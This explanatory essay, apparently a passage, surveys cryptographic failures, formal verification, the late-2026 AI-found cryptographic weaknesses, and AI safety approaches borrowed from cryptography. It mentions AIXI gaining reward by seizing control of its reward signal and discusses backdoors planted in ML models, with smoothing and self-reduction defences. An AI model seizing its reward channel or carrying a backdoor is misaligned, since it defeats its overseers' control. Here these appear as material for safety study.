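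A similar failure came to light in October 2026 at eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority (a company that vouches for the identity of websites). The private keys for eight of its intermediate certificates should have been random 384-bit numbers, but Greig (2026) reports in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* that one key was 4 and others were 56 and 115. Anyone who worked this out could have impersonated any website to browsers that trusted the certificates. Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026) attributes the weak keys to a script error that created them alongside the intended ones.

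The fault went unnoticed for 18 months and through two independent audits. The company says it has found no misuse. According to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, blocked the certificates within three hours of receiving a report. A simple check for tiny numbers would have caught these keys, but the only way to catch a finished Debian key was to compare it with a list of the weak ones, because randomness is a property of the process that produced the key.

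### Dual EC, a suspected trapdoor

The Debian fault was an accident, but many cryptographers believe that Dual EC, a random number generator that NIST standardized in 2006 with the NSA's involvement, contained a deliberate weakness. The generator's internal state is a secret number s, and it uses two fixed public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. At each step it outputs most of the x-coordinate of s·Q and takes the x-coordinate of s·P as its next state.

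In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out what would happen if whoever chose the points knew a number d for which P = d·Q. Then

*d·(s·Q) = s·(d·Q) = s·P*.

Someone who knew d could use one output to calculate the generator's next state, and so predict all later outputs. Each output leaves out 16 bits of the coordinate, so they would have to try only about 65,000 possibilities. Anyone else would have to solve a discrete logarithm problem to find d. The security arguments for the generator assume that the points are random, which users could not check.

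Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA knows d. In 2013, however, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to weaken standards, and Reuters reported that the agency had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. The following year, the network company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in its firewalls. Outside researchers worked out that somebody had taken over the trapdoor already in the generator just by replacing Juniper's own point Q with another one, which would let them decrypt traffic passing through the firewalls.

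### Heartbleed and verified code

Heartbleed, the best-known flaw in cryptographic software, was an input-checking error and involved no cryptography. To confirm that a connection is still alive, a TLS client can send the server a short text along with its length, and the server sends the text back. From 2012 to 2014, OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the actual length. A client could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory, sometimes including the server's private key.

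In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) repeat a common figure that up to 66 percent of websites were vulnerable to Heartbleed. Durumeric and colleagues estimated from scans that the flaw affected between 24 and 55 percent of popular sites with secure connections.

Formal verification can rule out errors of this kind. The programmer writes a precise specification, and a computer checks a proof that the code meets it for every possible input. HACL\*, a library that Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues introduced in 2017, comes with proofs that its code never reads or writes outside the memory it should use, computes the same function as the published standard, and never branches on a secret or uses one as a memory address. Firefox and the Linux kernel use parts of it, so verified code can be fast enough for practical use.

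Such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

The project started from existing fuzz tests, programs that feed random inputs to a library and check for crashes. It turned the expected result of each test into a statement about every input, which Claude then proved. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote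 into the program). There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs. Unlike a cryptographic guarantee, the claim needs no hardness assumption.

The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Nobody will read them, but the proof checker Rocq, whose core is a comparatively small program, has accepted them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of errors that the random tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat.

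The claim covers single-threaded programs, compiled for RISC-V processors, in a mathematical model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. It does not cover errors that arise when several threads run at once or when the hardware malfunctions, or other ways of calling the same libraries. Most servers have x86 or ARM processors, and the proofs do not apply to code compiled for those. The property is also narrow, since a program that printed its secret key and then exited normally would satisfy it.

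Set against the failures described above, the two kinds of proof would have helped as follows, assuming that they covered the affected code.

| Failure | Proof of no crashes or memory errors | Proofs of the HACL\* kind |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | Excludes it | Exclude it |
| KyberSlash | No help | Exclude it if the rules also forbid dividing secrets |
| Branches added by a compiler | No help | No help unless the proof covers the compiled code |
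| Debian's weak keys | No help | No help, since the library receives its randomness from outside |
| Spectre and power analysis | No help | No help |

Verified code also runs on software that may have no proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random testing of a verified version of the compression library zlib. The tests uncovered a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easy to produce, the difficult part is choosing the specification and the model. They work for a company that sells verification, but side-channel attacks support their argument. Spectre and Hertzbleed both exploited processor behavior missing from the models that most programmers had taken for granted.

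### Which has done more harm, bad code or broken mathematics?

Blessing and colleagues examined 312 vulnerabilities published between 2010 and 2020 in eight cryptographic libraries. Memory errors such as Heartbleed made up 37.2 percent, and only 27.2 percent were cryptographic issues. Those cryptographic issues include mistakes in implementing sound procedures, so not all of them reflect broken mathematics. The median vulnerability was open to attack for 4.18 years. Blessing and colleagues also cite earlier work by David Lazar and colleagues, who traced just 17 percent of 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities to cryptographic libraries themselves. Most of the others came from applications that misused a library.

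These figures count flaws, some of which may do no damage. Documented damage shows the same pattern, though the record is incomplete. Intruders used Heartbleed to steal about 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency, and the security company TrustedSec blamed it for the theft of 4.5 million patient records from an American hospital group. The clearest case of damage from broken mathematics is Flame, espionage malware discovered in the Middle East in 2012. Its makers used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft signature, so that Windows accepted the malware as an official update. The mathematics of MD5 had already failed in 2004, so Microsoft was also to blame for being slow to replace it.

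The theft of at least 45.7 million card numbers from the retailer TJX, disclosed in 2007, is an intermediate case. The thieves reportedly got in through a wireless network protected by WEP, a standard whose cipher had a weakness in its key setup and whose design exposed that weakness.

Implementation errors have therefore probably caused much more of the known harm. As Adi Shamir put it, "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated." This is to be expected if attackers look for the easiest way in, since trying Debian's 32,768 keys takes almost no effort.

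The known cases of harm may underrepresent broken ciphers, however. An agency that breaks a cipher can read recorded traffic without touching the victim's machines, and it has strong reason to keep the break secret. Britain hid from the public until the 1970s that it had broken the German Enigma machine during the war.

A fast attack on a hardness assumption also affects more programs than an implementation bug does, because it breaks every program that depends on the assumption, including those with no bugs. Heartbleed affected one library, and administrators could install a corrected version within days, although they then had to replace keys that might have leaked. If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 make the common 256-bit elliptic curves breakable in practice, HACL\*'s verified implementation of P-256 will fail along with all the others.

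## How does cryptography limit the damage when an assumption fails?

A mathematical break affects every program that relies on the broken assumption, so cryptographers prepare for breaks. Their precautions work well against some failures but hardly at all against others.

### Security margins

The simplest precaution is to use a scheme that is stronger than it needs to be. If a new attack halves the bits of security, as the AI-found attack on HAWK roughly did, a scheme that started with 256 bits still has 128. One that started with 128 has 64, so breaking it takes about 2^64 operations, fewer than the 2^73 that Boneh and Shoup assume a well-financed attacker can perform.

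CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms for classified systems, has wide security margins. It includes AES with a 256-bit key and the largest versions of the two main lattice standards, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87 (Stern, 2026). The added overhead is small, since ML-KEM-1024's public key is 1,568 bytes, only 384 more than the middle version's.

A security margin helps when attacks improve gradually, but it did not protect SIKE. The attack that broke the smallest version in about an hour also broke the largest in about 21 hours, although the designers had meant the largest to be as hard to break as AES-256.

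### Open competitions and spare standards

NIST usually chooses new algorithms through open competitions. It publishes its requirements, and teams from around the world submit full specifications and working software. Anyone may then publish attacks, and the entrants have a strong incentive to attack one another's designs. NIST drops candidates over several rounds. Fifteen designs entered the competition for AES in 1998, and two years later NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK failed during later competitions, before NIST had standardized any of them.

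NIST tries to keep a spare standard based on a different problem or design, because a competition can't catch every flaw. By Bernstein's count, a quarter of the schemes that survived the first round of NIST's post-quantum competition failed later. After Wang's attacks on MD5 and SHA-1, cryptographers feared for SHA-2, which has a similar structure. NIST held a competition for a new hash function and in 2012 chose Keccak, now SHA-3, partly because it works so differently from SHA-2 that one attack is unlikely to break both. SHA-2 has survived, and most systems still use it.

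Post-quantum cryptography also has backups. SLH-DSA is a signature standard whose security depends only on a hash function, and in 2025 NIST chose HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. Backups tend to be less efficient. The shortest SLH-DSA signatures are 7,856 bytes long, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA.

### Hybrid schemes

A hybrid scheme combines two schemes based on different assumptions, so that an attacker must break both. In a hybrid key exchange, the two parties run both key exchanges and hash the two secrets into a single key. The most common hybrid on the web combines ML-KEM-768 with X25519, a form of Diffie–Hellman on a 256-bit elliptic curve. X25519 adds only 32 bytes to ML-KEM-768's 1,184-byte public key.

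A short reduction shows that any attack on the hybrid gives an attack on each half. Someone who can break the hybrid can break an ML-KEM exchange on its own by generating an elliptic-curve exchange, attaching it to the ML-KEM exchange and running the attack on the pair. They can break an elliptic-curve exchange in the same way, by attaching an ML-KEM exchange they generated themselves.

The two secrets must be combined carefully. Suppose the ciphertexts c1 and c2 carry the secrets k1 and k2, and the final key is k1 ⊕ k2. In the chosen-ciphertext game, the attacker may request the key for any pair of ciphertexts except (c1, c2). It can therefore create its own ciphertext c2′, whose secret k2′ it knows, and request the key for (c1, c2′). It receives k1 ⊕ k2′ and can compute k1. A similar request gives it k2. The attack works even if both schemes are secure. Designers prevent it by hashing the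 ciphertexts together with the secrets, so that changing either ciphertext changes the key unpredictably.

Google and Cloudflare tested a hybrid of SIKE and X25519 in 2019. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, anyone who had recorded that traffic still had to break X25519 to read it.

How much a hybrid helps depends on whether its two assumptions would fail for the same reason. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of failing during a system's life. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. If they always share a cause, the chance of both failing is 5 percent, and the second scheme adds nothing. If only one of the five percentage points comes from an event that would break both schemes, and the remaining risks are independent, the chance of losing both is about 1.2 percent, nearly five times the independent figure.

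A single cause can break more than one scheme. A large quantum computer would break both halves of a hybrid of RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. A faulty random number generator can make any pair of schemes insecure. AI models that are good at cryptanalysis in general could find flaws in several unrelated schemes within a few years.

The French and German security agencies recommend hybrids during the move to post-quantum cryptography. But the NSA does not require them for classified systems, on the grounds that it trusts the lattice standards and that hybrids add complexity. Extra code can contain extra bugs, but most systems already include well-tested elliptic-curve code, so keeping it as one half of a hybrid seems worth the added complexity to protect against an unexpected break of lattice cryptography.

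### Replacing an algorithm

*NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) describes cryptographic agility as the ability to replace algorithms quickly when somebody finds a new mathematical shortcut. The web protocol TLS has had this ability for decades. A browser sends a list of the algorithms it supports and the server picks one, so administrators can introduce a new algorithm without waiting for everyone else to adopt it.

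This flexibility is dangerous if administrators leave the old algorithms switched on. In 2015, researchers described the Logjam attack, in which someone between a browser and a server alters the browser's request to ask for a deliberately weak 512-bit version of Diffie–Hellman from the 1990s, which many servers still supported. After a week of preparation for a commonly used prime, the researchers could compute the secret for each connection in about a minute.

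Removing an old algorithm can take years. Eight years after the first MD5 collisions, a Microsoft licensing service was still issuing certificates signed with MD5. Windows also accepted these certificates for signing software, which made the Flame malware's forged update possible. After researchers announced Flame's discovery in May 2012, Microsoft took six days to revoke the certificates involved.

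Some equipment cannot switch to a replacement algorithm. Many devices check the signature on new firmware, their built-in software, using an algorithm and a public key that the manufacturer fixed in the chip. If the algorithm fails, the chip will accept an attacker's firmware, and no software update can change that. The NSA (2026) warns that such parts may be impossible to update after purchase, so owners may have to replace the hardware. It also wants new systems to have spare memory and processing power, because a future algorithm may need more of both. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

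CNSA 2.0 includes two signature schemes for firmware, LMS and XMSS, whose security depends only on a hash function. Each signature uses up a one-time key, and reusing a key may let an attacker forge signatures. Tracking used keys would be awkward for a busy website, but a manufacturer signs few updates and can keep count.

### Recorded ciphertext

When a signature scheme fails, users can stop accepting its signatures. If a contract has to remain valid for decades, the parties can add a new signature while the old one is still trustworthy. Rejecting a scheme's signatures does not undo what an attacker has already done with a forgery, and some systems have no one who can revoke anything. Bitcoin owners, for example, authorize payments with signatures based on a 256-bit elliptic curve. A thief who could forge those signatures could take the coins, and no authority could reverse the payment.

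Encryption is harder to repair, because an eavesdropper can record ciphertext today and decrypt it if the scheme is later broken. Switching to a better scheme protects only new messages. In 1980, American codebreakers were still working on Soviet telegrams from the 1940s, which they could partly read because Soviet clerks had reused pages of one-time pads.

The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break it. If x + y is greater than z, some data will become readable too early. Suppose a hospital must keep medical records secret for 30 years and a break is 20 years away. The hospital should have switched ten years ago, and each year of delay exposes another year's records.

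Most web connections use a fresh key each time and then delete it, a practice called forward secrecy. It protects old messages if a thief later steals the server's long-term key, but not if the mathematical assumption behind the key exchange fails, because an attacker who recorded the connection can then compute the key from the recording. The attacker still has to break each connection separately, which limits the damage if each break takes a lot of computation.

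The amount of encrypted traffic that adversaries have stored is not public. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a June 2026 executive order said that foreign actors "may already be collecting" such traffic. By December, the NSA stated as fact that adversaries were collecting it, though its announcement gave no examples.

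### The review group's advice

Events in late 2026 tested these precautions, beginning with Anthropic's attack on structured lattices. Anthropic sent its results to members of CIRG, the cryptographers' review panel, on 16 November so the group could publish its assessment on the same day as the papers. Cryptographers had to check Chen's and Simon's algorithms in public after the news broke.

CIRG advised organizations to choose the highest security level that each application can support, to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and to design systems so that individual schemes can be replaced quickly. It also urged NIST and other standards bodies to approve more public-key schemes with diverse designs, even if they are less efficient. It saw no reason to delay the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires would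 break the systems now in use.

The advice about diversity is particularly relevant to the common hybrid of ML-KEM and X25519. Only the ML-KEM half offers any protection against a quantum computer. If the 256-bit elliptic curves turn out to be weak against ordinary computers too, as some outsiders suspect, ML-KEM would be the only protection against any attacker. A hybrid of ML-KEM and HQC would keep the protection of two unrelated assumptions in both cases.

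CIRG can assess only what companies show it. Its statement covers the lattice papers but not the discoveries reported two days later.

### The warnings of 2 December

On 2 December, the NSA told the operators of classified and military systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that recent discoveries by AI companies, together with quantum computing, posed a "significant threat". But on the same day, the NSA issued a joint statement with CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and the White House's cyber policy office, which said that there was no immediate and widespread threat. According to ABC News' *Do not ignore this* (2026), eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's guidance that night.

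None of these announcements named an affected algorithm, and people drew very different conclusions from them. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that his company had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal", and he told people to assume it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves (posts collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai, 2026). Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the migration a strategic priority rather than an emergency. A Futurism headline read *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026), but the NSA had not said this.

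The NSA's detailed guidance was more cautious than the headlines. The agency told operators to find and remove several algorithms, but Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the agency did not describe them as broken and had not approved any of them for national security systems anyway. It also suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet switch, which it would be unlikely to do if it knew of a practical attack on RSA at that size.

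By 5 December, officials and companies were trying to calm people down. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official as saying, "Bank accounts are not being drained." The price of Bitcoin had plunged that week, while shares in cybersecurity companies had soared. Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement the same day.

The public evidence as of 7 December 2026 was as follows.

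| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A quantum attack on structured lattices is faster than older ones for very large degrees | Published papers with computer-checked proofs, and CIRG's assessment |
| Some cryptography in current use has mathematical weaknesses | Confirmed by Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government, without technical details |
| The weaknesses affect RSA and elliptic curves | Prince's advice to assume so |
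| The weaknesses affect 256-bit elliptic curves in particular | Valsorda's inference from the NSA's list, and an unnamed source of Schneier's for one curve |
| Someone can use the weaknesses in a practical attack | No public evidence |

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls the disclosure "messy and confusing", partly because the public had to distinguish between two discoveries. The official statements of 2 December do not contradict each other. If replacing an algorithm takes years, operators should start well before anyone can exploit the weakness, especially if they must keep secrets for decades. But readers who did not know which algorithm was weak, or by how much, could not judge how urgent their own case was.

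### Is it better to keep the details secret?

A company that finds an ordinary software bug usually tells the vendor, waits for a repair and then publishes. A weakness in the mathematics takes much longer to repair, because everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it. Publishing the attack early could give it to criminals and foreign governments. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore restricted access to their findings and are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

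But secrecy may not last long enough. The two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months of each other, and they note that other countries have laboratories too. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew. If any intelligence agency found the weaknesses years ago, it may have been reading recorded traffic ever since, and replacing the algorithms now would not make those messages secret again.

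Withholding the names of the algorithms also makes upgrades riskier. An administrator who knew that only certain curves were weak could replace those first and test the change properly. Without that information, it is safer to assume everything is weak and replace it all at once. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade on the scale of the worldwide Y2K effort to fix software that could not handle dates after 1999, but without the years of planning and testing. He warns that hurried changes can take important systems offline. NIST could have given civilian organizations clearer advice, but Soghoian found that its one short statement, on 3 December, named no algorithms and did not seem to address the undisclosed findings. NIST did promise to move up its schedule for retiring the older algorithms.

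Naming the algorithms would also tell attackers where to look, which may be most of what they need if they have a capable AI model. But Valsorda and others have already published guesses about which algorithms they are, so attackers know the most likely targets. The case for naming the algorithms while keeping the method secret therefore looks fairly strong, unless the guesses are wrong.

Schneier trusts new schemes less than old ones, and the NSA's call surprised him. An organization that switches completely replaces an old assumption with a less tested one. Anthropic said its lattice results had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. A hybrid partly addresses this concern by keeping the old assumption alongside the new one.

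The government set its deadlines with quantum computers in mind. Matishak and Martin report that the June executive order requires federal agencies to protect their most important systems with post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, and to complete the whole migration by 2035. (Otto gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole transition.) Putting key exchange first makes sense if the attack is years away, because eavesdroppers can record ciphertext now and decrypt it once the attack works, whereas nobody can forge a signature until then.

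If an ordinary computer can exploit the undisclosed weakness, replacing RSA and elliptic-curve signatures becomes much more urgent. Many web connections already use ML-KEM to keep their data secret, but most websites still prove their identity with those signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI, which found the weakness, had planned to finish migrating their own systems several years from now. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

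## What have AI safety researchers taken from cryptography?

AI safety researchers have borrowed cryptographers' distrust of untested designs and their method of defining and proving security. Some have also borrowed the hope that a proof can settle whether a system is safe. These ideas have different supporters, and an objection to one does not necessarily apply to the others.

### The security mindset

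Schneier describes the security mindset as the habit of thinking about how to make a system fail, whereas ordinary engineers think about how to make it work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the idea to AI in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), a fictional dialogue between a philanthropist and a security expert.

The expert starts with the familiar point that an adversary can deliberately find rare bad inputs that random tests would miss. MIRI sees a danger in the search itself, even when no one is malicious, because any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never considered.

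An AI system pursuing a goal can cause trouble without an outside attacker. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, maximizes a reward signal that Hutter imagined its designers would control. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. This behavior would follow from AIXI's definition, not from a malfunction.

The dialogue contrasts the security mindset with "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them one by one. A paranoid programmer might encrypt a file of passwords and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. Hiding seven keys in seven places would add little, because a bug that lets an attacker read the disk directly would expose them all. The better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password. The system can still check passwords, but its security no longer depends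 on keeping the file secret.

MIRI applies the same reasoning to an AI that improves itself overnight. The AI's designers could try to guess how fast it might improve, but it would be safer to have the system measure its own progress and stop after a set amount until a programmer approves. This design works at any speed of improvement, provided the measurement and the stopping mechanism work. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, treats this way of thinking as most important for systems so new that their builders have no established practices to copy.

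Some readers doubt that the security mindset is a separate talent and think it is just paranoia, practised with more or less skill. A more serious objection is that the mindset cannot show that advanced AI will behave like an adversary. That needs separate arguments, such as that people cannot specify their goals precisely, or that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire resources. If those arguments are right, the mindset is appropriate. The mindset also provides no guarantee. Yudkowsky's first line of defence is to build an AI that does not want to cause harm, because he doubts that anyone could contain one much smarter than its designers. Cryptographers cannot choose their adversaries' motives, so they limit what the adversaries can compute.

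### The cryptographic method

In the opening lecture of MIT's course *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026), Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan propose studying trust in machine learning the way cryptographers study secrecy.

1. Define the task and the adversary, who may use any strategy but has limited computing time.
2. Define what makes a solution trustworthy.
3. Build a solution and prove that it is trustworthy if a stated assumption holds, or prove that under the assumption no solution can be.

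If the result is an impossibility proof, researchers can weaken the definition, restrict the adversary or look for a different assumption.

Researchers have applied the method to embeddings, which convert images into short lists of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. In 2021, Apple announced a system that would use an embedding called NeuralHash to compare users' photos with a database of illegal images. An attacker could try to make a harmless picture match an illegal one.

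A simple way to shorten a list of n numbers is to multiply it by a random matrix A with fewer than n rows. A classical theorem guarantees that, with high probability, this roughly preserves the distance between any two lists chosen independently of A. But an attacker who knows A can use linear algebra to find a nonzero list v that A turns into zeros. If the original list represents an image, adding v to it changes the image without changing the shortened list, called its embedding.

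Bogdanov, Rosen, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025) block this attack by allowing only lists of whole numbers between −b and b, which rules out most of the lists that linear algebra produces. Some allowed lists still shrink greatly under A, but no known efficient algorithm finds them. They assume that none exists and derive the embedding's security from that assumption. Vaikuntanathan says in *Cryptography and AI* that the usual assumptions, even those about lattices, do not suffice here.

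The new assumption only partly meets the standards cryptographers apply to one another. It is easy to test in public, since anyone can publish a random matrix and invite others to find a list that it shrinks. But few people have tried to refute it, and it comes close to restating what the embedding is supposed to achieve, a kind of assumption Goldwasser and Kalai warned against. Users also have to trust whoever generates the matrix, because that person can secretly keep the ability to create false matches, as with the points in Dual EC.

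Vaikuntanathan describes cryptography as theory-first, adversarial and maximalist, and machine learning as empirical, optimistic and pragmatic. He concedes that researchers "still do not have definition(s) of alignment", meaning a precise account of what it means for a model to do what people want. Cryptography's method therefore works for narrower properties but cannot yet be applied to alignment as a whole.

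Other safety researchers doubt that theory can do for deep learning what it did for cryptography. In their view, people who defend real systems make attacks steadily harder rather than seek airtight guarantees, and encryption is only one part of that work. Defenders of theory reply that cryptographers produced much of what makes computers secure by aiming at rigorous guarantees under stated assumptions. The record supports both sides, since good definitions have ruled out whole classes of attack, but most known damage came through faulty implementations. The sceptics' best argument is that cryptographers design a scheme so that they can prove something about it, whereas training produces a neural network without regard to whether anyone can analyse it.

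### Provably safe AI

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), the most ambitious proposal, accepts this point and concludes that most deployed systems should not be neural networks. It argues that mathematical proof is the strongest tool for controlling AI, because even a superintelligent system cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. It proposes that neural networks discover useful methods and that AI then rewrite them as ordinary programs. Each program would be proof-carrying code, an idea George Necula introduced in the 1990s, meaning that it comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Special hardware would check the proof and block any program without one.

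The plan relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for general mathematics that is only about 300 lines long. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI they did not trust, as long as they trusted the checker and had written the specification themselves. The plan would still depend partly on cryptography's assumptions, because the hardware would also use digital signatures and similar tools.

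*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, 2024) generalizes the idea. A guarantee needs a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The certificate may give an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

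Critics with experience of formal verification object that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory exhaustively checked parts of the Perseverance rover's landing computer. Their proofs covered design errors, but not broken transistors or the Martian atmosphere. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of that risk, so perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

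Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that DNA synthesis machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Proving that a new sequence is harmless would require predicting what it does inside a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one specially simplified cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the request to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He welcomes verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety, and he expects developers who use only verified software to lose out to competitors.

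Even with a correct proof about a machine, users would still have to establish that the machine they are using matches the one in the proof. This is harder with a chatbot that runs on someone else's servers.

Omohundro replies that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones with verification in mind. He adds that physicists already know the laws behind everyday phenomena, and that each branch of engineering has formal models and safety rules based on those laws. But scientists can know the laws without being able to compute their consequences, and they usually choose their approximations by experiment. He is more persuasive when he limits the goal to secure infrastructure. For example, a synthesis machine could come with a proof that its software rejects every order without a signed approval. The proof would cover only the software, and biologists would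 still have to decide which orders to approve.

Progress since 2023 has vindicated one part of the plan, because AI can now write proofs about real programs in bulk, as Claude did for 123 open-source libraries. Models of the world and specifications of harm have not advanced nearly as fast. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that turning a network's knowledge into verifiable code may require an AI as capable as a human, and that by then it could be too late.

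### Models that prove their answers

A less ambitious approach is to check each answer a neural network gives, without verifying the network itself. Suppose a model that scores 90 percent on an algebra benchmark answers a student's question with 42. The score is an average, so the student doesn't know whether 42 is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to answer a question and then prove to a verifier that the answer is correct.

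The verifier is a short program that a person has written and analysed. It may send the model several rounds of questions before it accepts or rejects the answer. For some problems one round is enough. If a model outputs 7 as the greatest common divisor of 77 and 91, it can also output the numbers 6 and −5 as a proof. The verifier checks that 7 divides both numbers and that 6 × 77 − 5 × 91 = 7. Any number that divides both 77 and 91 must also divide 7, so no common divisor can be larger than 7.

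Other verifiers use randomness. Suppose a model multiplies two 1,000 × 1,000 tables of numbers, A and B, and returns the table C. Repeating the work in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random list r of zeros and ones and check whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes at most three million. If C is wrong anywhere, the check detects the error at least half the time. Forty checks with fresh lists reduce the chance of accepting a wrong table to at most 2^−40. The model must commit to C before it sees r, so r serves the same purpose as a secret key in encryption.

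Amit and colleagues require the verifier to be sound:

*For every prover, every input and every wrong answer, the verifier accepts with probability at most s.*

This guarantee covers provers with unlimited computing power, so it needs no hardness assumption. The requirement on the model is weaker, because it only has to give an answer and convince the verifier with probability at least β on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. If β is 95 percent and s is 1 percent, the model must be right on at least 94 percent of those inputs. It may fail to produce a proof on an unusual input, but the user will know that it failed.

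Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such a model. It can imitate records of conversations in which the verifier accepted, or generate its own conversations and learn from those the verifier accepts. The second way works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. They count reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a common way to train language models, as an implementation of it. But that training alone gives users no guarantee. They would also have to run a sound verifier on each answer, and the programs that assign rewards in practice, such as software tests, can accept wrong answers.

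In principle, verifiers of this type exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP. But somebody has to define a correct answer and write a verifier for it, and nobody knows how to do that for a medical diagnosis. Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier as well, which extends the idea to more tasks but gives up the proof that the verifier is sound. A person could also act as the verifier, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that performs every check exactly.

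*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) observes that research on proofs about whole models has mostly proved that someone carried out a computation correctly, and has seldom established statistical facts about the model. A company could prove that it ran the training program it promised, and the model could still be inaccurate or unsafe.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

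A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a malicious trainer plants in a model and can later trigger with chosen inputs. The customer may be able to neutralize a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) compares this to washing one's hands without first checking them for germs.

One method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to the input many times and returns the model's most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this answer stays the same for every change to the input smaller than

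*R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)*,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that give the most common answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and p is 97.7 percent, R is 1. The theorem holds for any model and any attacker, without a hardness assumption. However, it guarantees only that the answer is stable. A trainer who corrupts the model on a whole neighbourhood of inputs gets a stable wrong answer.

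A stronger method uses random self-reducibility, the property that makes all discrete logarithms modulo a given prime about equally hard. If a saboteur has rigged a calculator to give wrong sums for a few secret pairs of numbers, a user can still add x and y by picking a random r, computing (x + r) + (y − r), and repeating with new values of r. The most common result is almost certainly right, because the calculator receives randomly shifted numbers instead of the pair the saboteur targeted.

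The same trick works for polynomials. Suppose a model is meant to compute a quadratic function of many variables modulo a large prime, and it is wrong on at most one ninth of all inputs. To find the true value at a point x, the user takes the following steps.

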